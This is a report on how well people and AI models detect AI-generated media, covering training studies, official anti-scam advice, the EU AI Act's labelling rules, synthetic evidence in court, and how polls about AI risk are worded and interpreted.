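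Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, report the largest gain. They asked 45 people at the Australian National University to rate about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Participants knew which faces were AI-made but had to work out from the examples how the six qualities differed between AI and real faces. The training took about an hour.

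In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues tested people before and after training, using faces that had not appeared in the training. In one test, people had to pick the AI-made face from a set that also contained two real ones. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%. Under signal detection theory, those scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.23 before training and 1.65 after it. A general suspicion of faces could not have produced the gain, because every set contained exactly one fake.

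All 45 participants improved after training. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation, and a team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the result with new participants. The training also worked when it was given online.

The table compares these results. Only Gray and colleagues report d′ and c, and the other values are calculated from average scores.

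| Study | What participants received | d′ without | d′ with | c without | c with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somoray and Miller | List of ten cues | 0.51 | 0.56 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | Five minutes on rendering errors, with feedback | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | Five minutes on rendering errors, with feedback | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
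| Li and colleagues | A few example images | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| *Fooling the Mind Twice*, FakeAVCeleb | Feedback, then the same videos again | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Deepfake Detection Challenge | Feedback, then the same videos again | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Dawel and colleagues | About an hour of rating labelled faces | 0.23 | 1.65 | not applicable | not applicable |

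Every intervention in the table except the list of cues raised d′, so training can do more than make people suspicious. Even the best result would not make a "fake" verdict reliable where fakes are rare. A viewer with a d′ of 1.65 and a neutral cut-off catches about 80% of fakes and wrongly flags about 20% of real items. If one face in 100 were fake, fewer than 4% of the faces this viewer flagged would be fake.

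### How long gains last and whether they carry over

Some participants in the Southampton study took a shortened version of the programme and still performed above chance on a surprise test 20 days later. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* retested people after two weeks. Those who had received guidance still did better than the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Gray and colleagues did no follow-up, and Dawel and colleagues list durability as an open question. The evidence for these programmes therefore extends to only about three weeks.

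A bigger uncertainty is whether training works on faces from other generators. The Southampton programme used faces from StyleGAN2, and the Australian and Gray programmes used faces from StyleGAN3. Both generators are several years old. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the team still needs to find out whether the training works for other AI-generated faces.

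Some lessons from this training could apply to other generators. Generators that work from written prompts tend to make faces that look too polished, and trainees at Southampton learn to treat polish as a warning sign. But they also learn to ignore smooth skin, and skin texture was the only cue associated with higher accuracy on the ChatGPT and Imagen portraits that Kim and colleagues studied. A rule that works for one generator could therefore lead people to ignore the best clue for another.

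Training people to spot errors is likely to become less useful as the errors disappear. Gray and colleagues cite research on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the document. Training helped when the images had blurred hair and jawlines, but it had no effect when other researchers removed such flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin. The qualities that Dawel's team trained people to notice may stay useful for longer because they come from how generators learn, but nobody has yet tested this on a newer generator.

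### Confidence after training

Training would leave people worse off if it raised their confidence but not their skill. Somoray and Miller checked for this and found that average confidence in individual verdicts was 74% with or without the list of cues.

Their results also show that measured confidence depends on how the question is asked. Participants were 61% accurate, and their confidence in individual verdicts averaged 13 points higher. But when asked afterwards how many of the 20 videos they had judged correctly, they guessed about 10, although they had got about 12 right. They may have chosen 10 because they knew pure guessing would yield that score. The confidence scale may also have raised their ratings of individual verdicts, because it ran from 50% to 100% and people tend to choose answers near the middle, which was 75%.

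*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) that tested three kinds of training on StyleGAN faces. One group studied visual errors, another saw how a generator produces faces, and a third did both. All three groups became more accurate and more confident than untrained people, but it is unclear from this result whether they were more confident in the right answers.

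Dawel and colleagues found that participants' confidence became well calibrated only after training, and that they also grew more confident in their correct judgements. Some of this may follow from the rise in d′. If so, the better calibration would last only as long as the skill does, and someone trained on StyleGAN3 faces could be just as confident about faces from a newer generator but less accurate.

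## Advice and rules that rely on people spotting fakes

Calls for public vigilance tend to mix up spotting fakes and checking whether something is real. Spotting means judging an item by looking or listening, while checking means getting information another way, such as calling back on a known number, finding the original source of a video or asking for an agreed family password. A mother who can't tell a cloned voice from her daughter's can still check who is calling by hanging up and ringing her daughter's phone.

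Almost all the experiments tested whether people could spot fakes, so they provide little evidence about how well checking works. One clear advantage of checking is that it doesn't get harder as the fakes improve.

### Official advice

The FBI counted AI scams for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and roughly $893 million in losses, according to Kent State University's *Artificial Intelligence Scams*. That is about $40,000 per complaint. The true total is probably higher, because victims who never learned that a scammer had used AI would not have mentioned it.

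Some official bodies still advise people to look for flaws. In May 2025 the FBI told the public to watch for "distorted hands or feet", inaccurate shadows and unnatural movements. It repeated the sentence word for word in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) and in a July 2026 alert about scammers who pose as FBI staff. The American Bankers Association Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), an infographic made with the FBI, suggests checking whether the person blinks too much or too little. ESMA's *Online financial frauds and scams in an Artificial Intelligence world* (2025), a factsheet from the EU's financial supervisors, mentions robotic voices and misaligned lips.

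Other advice relies only on checking, not on spotting fakes. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* warns people not to trust a caller's voice, even if it sounds like a relative. The British government's Stop! Think Fraud page *How to spot phone fraud* tells people to hang up and contact the organisation themselves. Friends Against Scams, a UK National Trading Standards campaign, goes further and tells people not to rely on glitches, because the technology improves every few months.

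| Source | Flaws to look or listen for | Ways to check |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, December 2025 | Hands, faces, jewellery, shadows, movement, call lag | Call a number found independently; family secret word |
| FBI, July 2026 | The same list | Type the official site's address directly; consult reputable news or official channels |
| ABA Foundation, 2025 | Blinking, hair, teeth, lighting, flat voice | Trusted numbers; reverse image search; codewords |
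| ESMA, December 2025 | Robotic voice, lip movements, shadows | Call a known number; family safe word |
| FTC, undated | None | Call a known number; ask a personal question; call another relative |
| Stop! Think Fraud, undated | None | Call a number from a bill, bank card or official website |
| Friends Against Scams, undated | None; warns against relying on them | Call a known number; family code word |

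The organizations that list flaws also admit their lists have limits. The FBI says AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify", and asks people to listen closely for cloned voices that "can sound nearly identical" to real ones. None of the lists mentions skin texture, the only cue associated with higher accuracy in Kim and colleagues' portrait data.

A bigger weakness is that some of the advice makes checking depend on people first suspecting a fake. The FBI tells people to seek help "when in doubt", and ESMA tells them to stop and verify if they have even minor doubts. But the experiments on confidence showed that people often feel sure when they are wrong.

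Friends Against Scams avoids this problem by telling people to judge the request instead of the voice or picture. It suggests that households wait at least an hour before answering any urgent request for money. The rule applies however convincing the fake is, and it does little harm when the request is genuine, since most real emergencies can wait for a call back.

Checking can also fail if the criminal controls the phone line or website the victim uses. Caller ID is easy to falsify, and Friends Against Scams warns that criminals can sometimes keep a line open after the victim hangs up, so it recommends calling back from a different phone. The scammers in the FBI's July alert copied the bureau's complaint website, which could catch somebody who searched for the real one. The FTC suggests asking a caller something only the real person would know, such as what kind of dog they have, but it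 also warns that scammers collect details from social media. Photos of the dog may be there, so a password the family has never written online is safer.

Checking is harder for a video in a public feed, because there is nobody to call back. The viewer has to find the source or see whether a reliable outlet has confirmed the event, and a genuine eyewitness video may go unconfirmed for hours.

### What the EU's AI Act assumes about observers

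Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets rules for providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they have three main duties concerning synthetic media and chatbots:

- Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
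- Providers must mark AI-generated output in a form that machines can read.
- Deployers must visibly or audibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has had proper human review or editorial control.

The exception for obvious cases applies only to the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI, so a company can't leave a deepfake unlabelled on the grounds that an observant person would spot it.

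The exception, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, applies only if the interaction with AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", considering the circumstances and context. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 do not let companies assume that customers will recognise a chatbot. There must be "almost no doubt left" that the other party is artificial, DLA Piper (2026) reports. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use may meet this standard, but a chatbot on a consumer helpdesk does not.

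Detection experiments support the strict reading, although they mostly concern media and not conversations. Even Kim and Kim's volunteers, who knew they were looking for fakes, misjudged about 15% of portraits, an error rate far too high to fit "almost no doubt". Accuracy on those portraits also fell steeply with age, so an average observer is a poor guide to everyone else. The guidelines partly allow for this by setting a higher standard where the foreseeable audience may include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

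Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the provider must show that the exception applies. A survey in which most customers say they can recognise a chatbot would be weak evidence, because self-ratings poorly predict how well people spot AI-generated media. A provider could instead let customers talk to the system and then ask whether they had been talking to a person.

The EU changed some of the dates shortly before the rules took effect. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave extra time only for machine-readable marks on older systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling adds a later date for its signatories.

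| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Notices about AI interactions, labels on deepfakes and public-interest text, and marks from systems that reach the market from this date |
| 2 December 2026 | Marks from systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Tools that detect one provider's watermarks must work together with those of other providers, under the code of practice |

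People's ability to recognise fakes still matters for the labelling duty, because the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and that falsely appears authentic. This is wider than the usual meaning, since it covers objects, places and events as well as people, but it excludes content that no audience would take as genuine. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, chatbots, AI-generated text* points out that the draft guidelines used a different observer for deepfakes, requiring deployers to consider the mixed audience that would actually see the content, not just its average member. That test is better for media that spread widely, but a deployer who applies it already knows the content is fake, and may therefore find it more obviously artificial than viewers will.

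The Act's labelling duty also doesn't cover private individuals who make deepfakes at home and post them on social media, unless they regularly earn money from doing so. Criminals who do earn money from deepfakes have no intention of labelling them.

### Synthetic evidence in court

Judges and jurors sometimes have to decide whether a photograph is genuine. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested how well lay people do this with the kind of picture that appears in consumer and insurance disputes. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of subjects such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a prompt to recreate each one. Six image generators then produced 1,200 synthetic versions, and the researchers did not pick out the best ones. In an online test, 136 adults each judged ten real and ten synthetic images.

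Participants were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure". They missed 34.6% of the synthetic images and rejected 35.8% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.76 (0 is chance) and almost no bias towards either answer. On the two hardest generators, they caught 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues call this indistinguishable from chance, but the d′ values are about 0.33 and 0.39 when the real images that participants rejected are taken into account. People could therefore recognise even these fakes slightly better than chance, but far too unreliably to settle a dispute.

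Receipts were the worst case for honest claimants. Participants rejected 51.3% of the real ones, often because of creases, warping or poor alignment, which are normal in printed till receipts. A list of flaws to look for could lead people to reject even more real receipts. Participants wrote 98% of their comments in Chinese, so some may have been judging receipts from countries whose formats they didn't know, which would inflate the rejection rate.

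Participants' confidence rose with their accuracy but was much too high. On the scale Tan and colleagues used to convert ratings to percentages, participants were about 85% sure on average, 20 points above their score. When they said they were completely certain, they were wrong 18% of the time.

The best argument for leaving authenticity to judges and jurors is that they don't have to rely on the picture alone. They can hear from the person who took it, ask for the original file, compare it with other exhibits and trace who has handled it. Participants in the experiment could do none of this and couldn't even zoom in, and Tan and colleagues caution that their results don't represent judges or jurors. They cite an early case in which a California court rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and sanctioned those who had submitted it.

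Tan and colleagues describe customers who allegedly claimed refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, while platforms and service centres could not tell whether the pictures were real. Nobody will take testimony in disputes this small. The researchers propose treating all visual evidence as open to challenge, but if challenges are easy to make and hard to answer, honest customers with creased receipts will lose out too.

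### Public education

Education is cheap and can protect people where no company or regulator can, such as on a phone call. Friends Against Scams argues in a factsheet, without giving figures, that someone who has heard of voice cloning is very hard to scam with it. Prior knowledge of deepfakes didn't reliably help the warned viewers in Lewis and colleagues' study spot them, but those viewers could only look at the clips. Knowing that cloning exists might still persuade someone to call back and check.

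The evidence for teaching people to spot fakes is much weaker than the prominence of flaw lists suggests. Somoray and Miller's ten tips made almost no difference. Longer courses did improve people's skill, but they used faces from generators that are now several years old. Lessons on checking would not go out of date in the same way. Researchers could test these lessons by sending harmless imitation scams to volunteers who had agreed in advance and counting how many called back to check.

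Education also reaches people unevenly. O'Rourke reports that in the CNET survey, 36% of baby boomers and 29% of Generation X did nothing to check whether images or videos were genuine, compared with 25% of all social media users.

### Labels and provenance records

An "AI-generated" label on a video requires no detection skill from the viewer, and it works as well on a flawless fake as on a crude one. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must generally mark images, audio and video in at least two ways, such as a signed record attached to the file and an invisible watermark. They must also offer a detection tool, free in most cases. Paul, Weiss reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026.

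Watermarks don't cover all AI-generated media, however. The code exempts text of under about 150 words. Tan and colleagues note that some commercial generators don't add watermarks, that people can run open models without them, and that someone can remove a watermark by having a second model slightly repaint the image. Visible labels are even easier to remove. One of the six generators in their experiment put a watermark in the corner of every picture, and the researchers removed it by masking the bottom 8% of the image.

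People also have to notice labels and believe them. Half the respondents in CNET's survey wanted better labelling of AI content, but only 30% said they looked for labels. This may matter less for the EU's labels, which must be visible without searching. The survey can't show how many people would notice a label while scrolling, or trust it if they did.

Labelling only some AI-made posts also affects how people see unlabelled posts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and 60 of those are labelled. Of the 940 unlabelled posts, 40 (about 4%) are AI-made, so a viewer is right to trust an unlabelled post somewhat more than before. But those 40 will include nearly all the posts made to deceive.

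Provenance records may therefore be more useful for proving that something is real. If cameras signed each photograph when it was taken, an honest customer could show that a picture of a broken screen came from a camera and had not been altered since. This would not require forgers to cooperate, but it would disadvantage people with older phones until such cameras were common.

### Duties on platforms and banks

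Banks and platforms can act even when the victim is fooled. The FBI's July alert describes AI-generated videos on social media in which a senior FBI leader appeared to send people to the fake complaint site. The real complaint centre has no social media accounts, so a platform could remove any account claiming to represent it without examining the videos. Article 50 doesn't require this, because it applies to those who provide or use AI systems, not those who only host the results.

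Banks can delay a suspicious payment or share the loss. Since October 2024, British rules have required them to consider refunding customers whom criminals manipulated into transferring money, in many cases up to £85,000, according to Friends Against Scams. The average loss in the FBI's figures is well below that limit. Americans have less reason to expect help, as the FTC has written that a bank will "probably not" stop a transfer to a scammer.

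Refund rules give banks a financial reason to improve their checks, but they don't cover every payment method. The FTC warns that scammers often demand gift cards or cryptocurrency, which are hard to recover. Refunds might also make some customers less careful, though the shame that Friends Against Scams describes among victims suggests that most people would still want to avoid being deceived.

### Automated detection

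Fatigue doesn't affect detection software, and the best of it now does better than people on some material. Kim and colleagues found that none of 14 AI models available in June 2026 clearly beat adults in their twenties on portraits. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. People in their sixties scored 65.9%, so a tool this accurate would help older people most.

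The paper's title adds that the models have not overtaken people's "calibration", meaning the balance between suspicion and trust. The problem was each model's lean towards one answer, not its stated confidence. Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was about 6 points too low. But Sol leaned towards "real", with a c of +0.44, whereas Fable 5 leaned towards "AI". Sol missed about 13% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged only one real photograph in 66, while all of Fable 5's mistakes were real photographs it called AI. Sol's "AI" verdicts and Fable 5's "real" verdicts are therefore the more reliable ones.

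A bias like this is easier to correct than a poor ability to tell fakes from real images, because a developer can move the cut-off. Tan and colleagues gave their evidence photographs to four AI models, which never called a real photograph synthetic but caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and 6% of those from the hardest generator. The researchers then combined each verdict with the model's confidence in it to rank the images by how synthetic they seemed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people, so a different cut-off could help it catch more fakes.

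Moving the cut-off would not fix everything. Three specialised detectors caught 0%, 1% and 9% of the same fakes. People and the AI models made different mistakes, but both were wrong on 15% of the images, so combining their verdicts could not reliably catch those. The four models are older than Sol and Fable 5, which might do better on this material. However, Kim and colleagues' portraits came from generators available in July 2025 and had been online since that August, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

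Models' inconsistency is a particular problem for courts, because each side in a dispute could rerun a model until it got the answer it wanted. When Kim and colleagues ran each model six times, changing the labelled examples it saw first, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images. Fable 5 was the most consistent, changing its answer on 11%. The models' explanations would not help a judge choose between conflicting answers. In Tan and colleagues' test, 96% of the reasons GPT-5.1 gave for calling an image real were stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible errors.

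## What the gap means for polls on AI risk and their use in policy

Governments also learn about AI from opinion polls, in which people describe their own skills, experiences and fears. Because self-ratings predict measured skill so poorly, some of these answers are weak evidence for the claims based on them, while others are unaffected. Readers can tell which are which by asking what could show an answer to be wrong.

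### Five kinds of poll question

The examples in the table below come from three surveys and an article. For *Support for deepfake regulation*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) asked 1,361 people in Switzerland how far they agreed with statements about deepfakes. *Face Value* (2026), a report by the security software company Malwarebytes, surveyed 1,500 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland about scams and AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) interviewed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an Our World in Data article, quotes a question that Quinnipiac asked in September.

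| Kind of question | Example | Result | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | "I am able to distinguish deepfakes from real media content" (Vogler and colleagues) | Average agreement 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 | A detection test |
| Experience | Whether the person received a voice-cloned call in the past year (Malwarebytes) | 16% had | A record of which calls were cloned |
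| Forecast | Whether advances in AI will decrease or increase job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 70% expected a decrease | Later employment figures |
| Worry | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (Quinnipiac, quoted by Roser) | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Nothing |
| Policy preference | Whether the government is "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not" (Quinnipiac) | 74% said it is not | Nothing, as a statement of what people want |

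The detection evidence most undermines poll answers in which people rate their own skill. People's self-ratings before a test had a correlation of only about 0.1 with their scores. A poll can still measure how capable people feel, which may affect whether they check things, but not how capable they are. AP-NORC found that 36% of Americans in 2024 and 37% in 2026 thought it was easy to know whether information is true. Image and video generators improved greatly in those two years, so the steady self-rating could hide a fall in skill.

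Reports of experience have a different weakness, because people can't report fakes they never discover. *Face Value* reports that 16% of adults have received a voice-cloned call from someone they knew. That figure depends on three quantities: p, the share of people who received such a call; n, the share of recipients who realised it; and s, the share of non-recipients who wrongly believe they received one.

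share reporting a cloned call = p × n + (1 − p) × s

Suppose 30% of people in one town received a cloned call and half of them realised it, while 1% of those who received none wrongly suspect that a genuine call was cloned. In another town, only 5% received a cloned call and half of them realised it, but 14% of those who received none wrongly suspect a genuine call. About 16% of people in both towns would tell a pollster they had received a cloned call. If the cloning in the first town then improved so that only a fifth of the recipients realised, the reported share would fall to about 7%, even though the number of cloned calls stayed the same.

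The age pattern in such reports is also ambiguous. Malwarebytes found that 67% of Generation Z reported encountering an AI-driven scam, compared with 30% of baby boomers and older people. Younger people may receive more scams, or notice more of them, since they do better in most detection tests. They may also be more likely to mistake genuine messages for scams, as younger viewers in the Tom Cruise experiment were more suspicious even when every clip was real.

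Academic surveys have the same problem. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on the effects of deepfakes, describes studies that asked people whether they had ever shared a deepfake they later learned was a hoax. People with higher cognitive ability were less likely to say they had. The review argues that the question misses people who never realized they had shared one, so it can't establish who spreads the most deepfakes.

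Detection experiments can sometimes give an early indication of whether a forecast will prove right. AP-NORC asked whether AI will make it easier or harder to know what information about the government is true, and 34% of respondents said harder, 22% easier and 43% neither. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' experiment were worse at spotting recent AI videos than older fakes, which fits the "harder" answer. However, people usually see government information with a source attached, and those viewers saw silent clips without one.

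Worries can't be marked right or wrong like answers on a test, but readers can still infer too much from them. Roser concludes from the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned about human survival that most Americans believe there is such a risk. This is reasonable if "a risk" means any chance above zero. A person who puts the chance at 1% could be very concerned, because the loss would be so great. YouGov (2026) reports a poll for The Economist in which 22% of Americans agreed and 50% disagreed with a claim about AI, and concludes that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Both results can be true of the same public, since the first poll measured concern about a possibility and the second measured agreement with a claim.

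People's policy preferences can rest on mistaken beliefs, even though the preferences themselves can't be marked right or wrong. In *Partisan self-interest is an important driver for people's support*, a study of online political advertising, researchers estimate that Republicans would support stricter rules significantly less if they knew how targeted advertising had affected the 2016 presidential election, because they underestimated how much it might have helped their own party. Similarly, people might oppose safeguards against AI-made media because they overrate their own ability to spot it, or demand them because they overestimate how easily others are fooled.

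### From "hard to tell" to "can't tell"

In June 2026, a Malwarebytes survey led to the widely repeated claim that nine in ten people can no longer distinguish AI content from real content, but no respondent took a detection test. *Face Value* reports that 85% agreed it is hard to tell scams apart from the real thing. The accompanying press release adds that 88% said it is becoming harder to tell what online content is genuinely human or real (Malwarebytes, 2026).

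Malwarebytes stated both findings more strongly in its headings than respondents had in their answers. It announced in the press release that 85% of people "can't tell a scam from the real thing", and it titled the first chapter of *Face Value* "Nearly 9 in 10 can't tell what's real from AI anymore". The company's blog post, *88% of people struggle to tell what's real online* (2026), stayed closer to the answers, and its text reports that 85% said it "can be hard" to recognise a scam.

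News outlets then repeated the stronger version. Help Net Security wrote that nearly nine in ten adults say they can no longer tell real from AI-generated content, and that this share had risen from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026, but those percentages are about scams. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran an equally strong headline, *Nine out of 10 people can't tell what's real online* (2026), but the article's opening paragraphs describe people who are "sometimes unable" to tell.

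Each change of wording matters. A task can be hard for someone who usually succeeds at it, and someone whose success rate has slipped from 99% to 95% can truthfully say that it is becoming harder. Many scams involve no AI, and most AI-made pictures aren't scams. The rise from 66% to 85% is also doubtful as a trend. The earlier figure comes from a survey about mobile phone threats, in which only 15% strongly agreed that they could detect a scam (Malwarebytes, 2025). People who have just answered questions about deepfakes and voice cloning may give a gloomier answer than people who have just answered questions about their phones.

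In detection experiments, people usually score low enough to justify saying that AI-generated media is "hard" to spot, but they also usually do better than guessing, so saying they "can't" spot it is too strong.

Malwarebytes has an interest in the strong version, since *Face Value* also promotes its scam-detection tool. Its figures also differ between documents, with the share of people who have created a family password at 18% in *Face Value* and 13% in the press release.

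### Pew's 76% and 53%

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans said it is important to be able to tell what AI made, and 53% doubted that they could. Pew presents these results side by side and accurately describes them as measures of importance and of people's trust in their own ability. A reader could easily remember them as evidence that Americans lack a skill they consider essential, but showing that would require testing the skill.

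The two percentages alone don't determine how many people hold both views. If 76% of adults think it is important to be able to spot AI-generated media and 53% doubt they can, the overlap is between 29% and 53% of adults. A policymaker who wants to know how many people feel exposed needs the actual share, which only a cross-tabulation of the two answers would give.

The 76% is good evidence that people care about where media come from, but not that they want a particular remedy, because the question didn't mention labels or laws.

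In its newsletter *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026), Pew Research Center used the confidence figure as context for fake pictures of the conflict. Pew wrote that relatively few Americans are highly confident that they can spot AI-generated media. Its survey nine months earlier supports that, since 12% chose the top two answers, but the figure can't show how many people the fake war images deceived.

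Other Pew questions are about attitudes, so the answers don't need to be checked against detection scores. In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 71% said they would like a political candidate less after learning that AI had helped write a speech they enjoyed, and 41% said they would feel worse about a customer service conversation after learning that it was with a chatbot. The detection evidence doesn't undermine these answers, but people who can't recognise AI-written text will react this way only if somebody tells them. This is an argument for disclosure that doesn't depend on how well people think they can detect AI.

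### Who supports regulation

If people supported regulation because they doubted their own ability to detect deepfakes, inaccurate self-ratings would distort the demand for it. Vogler and colleagues found that people who felt better able to detect deepfakes supported regulation very slightly more, the opposite of what they had predicted in a registration made before collecting their data in September 2023. Each extra point of self-rated ability on the seven-point scale went with 0.05 points more support, after adjusting for age, gender, education, trust and perceived risks. The expected difference in support between people with the lowest and highest possible self-ratings is therefore only 0.3 points.

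Support was measured as average agreement with four statements, for example that deepfakes should be banned and that the government should regulate them. It averaged 5.1 out of 7. Perceived risk predicted support far better than self-rated ability did. Each extra point of perceived risk to the media was associated with 0.33 points more support, or 2 points across the whole risk scale.

Participants also believed that deepfakes influence other people more than themselves, a pattern researchers call third-person perception. They rated the influence on their own opinions at 3.5 and on the Swiss population at 4.7. As Vogler and colleagues expected, participants who saw more influence on others were more likely to support regulation, but each additional point of perceived influence predicted only 0.07 points more support. Vogler and colleagues cite an American study of fake news in which third-person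 perception predicted support for media literacy teaching but not for regulation, so the link may also depend on which remedy is proposed.

Links this small could come from the format of the questions. Participants rated their agreement with statements about their own ability, the effect on others and the need for rules, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on whether AI models share this tendency, cites an estimate that it shifts survey answers by around 10%. People with this tendency would have reported slightly higher ability and slightly stronger support for regulation, even if the two were unrelated.

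Many participants may also have formed their opinions during the survey, since only 57% had heard of deepfakes beforehand. Their answers are still real preferences, but a debate or scandal could easily change them.

Yan and colleagues came closest to testing whether doing the task changes people's views. In their bot-spotting experiment, the share of participants who favoured the strictest rules on bots rose from 27.1% before the task to 38.6% after it. People whose confidence fell during the task moved further towards strict rules, as did people who came to think that bots influence others more. But changes in these and other perceptions, together with age, education and party, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far people's policy views moved.

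The experiment had no feedback and no control group, so it can't show what happens when people find out how well they did. Thinking about bots during the task could have been enough to make people stricter, and their average estimate of the share of accounts that are bots rose from 32% to 38%. Yan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should be cautious when interpreting public opinion on the subject because it can be reactive. An 11-point increase after one short task supports that advice, whatever the cause.

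### Wording, "don't know" and who answers

Roser compared five recent American surveys that used random sampling and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. The size of the gap between negative and positive views depended heavily on the question. The table includes three of these surveys, AP-NORC's poll, and a poll from *What Do People Really Think About AI?* in the newsletter Second Raven. The Second Raven poll borrowed a statement that the polling firm Ipsos uses. The figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* concern the next decade.

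| Survey | Question | Positive | Negative | Neither, both or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | Whether AI will do more to help or hurt society | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Impact on the United States | 17% | 42% | 41% |
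| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | More good or more harm in your day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Second Raven, October 2025 | AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks" | 50% agree | 20% disagree | 30% |

Pew offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37% chose it. Quinnipiac doesn't read out a middle answer, and only 11% chose neither side. This difference alone can turn a ratio of almost six to one between the two sides into one of less than two to one.

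Second Raven found more positive than negative answers, contrary to Roser's title. The habit of agreeing can't explain this by itself. If 10 percentage points of the agreement were habit, and all of those people really disagreed, the result would still be 40% positive and 30% negative. The subject of the question probably matters more. Second Raven had an AI interviewer ask its 500 respondents what they were thinking about as they answered, and those thinking about their own daily experience gave nearly the opposite answers from those thinking about society. YouGov found a similar split. In its poll, 37% expected AI to affect them positively and 35% negatively, but for the economy the figures were 17% and 41%. Roser's conclusion holds for opinions of AI in general but is weaker for opinions of the products people use.

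An explicit "don't know" option can reveal how many people have no firm view. Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, "or don't you know enough about it to say", and 46% chose that option. When it asked whether the government does enough to regulate AI and offered only yes or no, 13% didn't know or didn't answer. The questions differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the option's effect. But many of the 74% who want more regulation might also have chosen "don't know" if the question had offered it.

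Polls can also show few "don't know" answers because of how pollsters record them. Pew Research Center (2026) notes in its February 2026 questionnaire that it combines "don't know" answers from telephone respondents with refusals and with questions that online respondents skipped. The combined figure is a count of missing answers, so it doesn't measure how many people were uncertain.

Roser left out opt-in panels, citing one opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its random sample, the figure was 3%. The careless or insincere answers behind such results distort estimates of rare things most. If 5% of respondents said yes to everything, a true share of 85% would come out as 86%, but a true share of 5% would nearly double, to just under 10%.

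Reports of harm are often in that low range. In *Face Value*, 10% of adults said someone had used AI to generate sexually explicit content of them without permission. Malwarebytes says it balanced and weighted its online sample but doesn't mention random selection. The figure could be right, and it would miss people who never learned of such images, but the method can't rule out a true share of 5%.

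### Poll figures in policy

The case for using polls as evidence of what the public wants is strong. Annenberg found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Quinnipiac, which polls by telephone and words its question differently, found 74%. In a democracy these wishes count whether or not people can spot a deepfake, and Vogler and colleagues' results suggest that how people rate their own ability to do so hardly affects what they want.

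Poll answers about AI risk are less informative about how much people care. In the Yale Youth Poll, the AI risks that worried voters most were AI-generated misinformation and the weakening of independent thinking. But when voters compared pairs of issues from a list of 30, they picked AI as more important to their vote only 24% of the time, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

People's policy preferences also change with the information they see first. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that messages about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A campaign on either side could use the same effect.

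Clear cases of a bill or hearing that relies on people's ratings of their own ability to detect AI-generated media are hard to find. Polls on AI tend to influence policy less directly, through commissioned research, advocacy and public warnings, and the poll figures support the claims better in some of these uses than in others.

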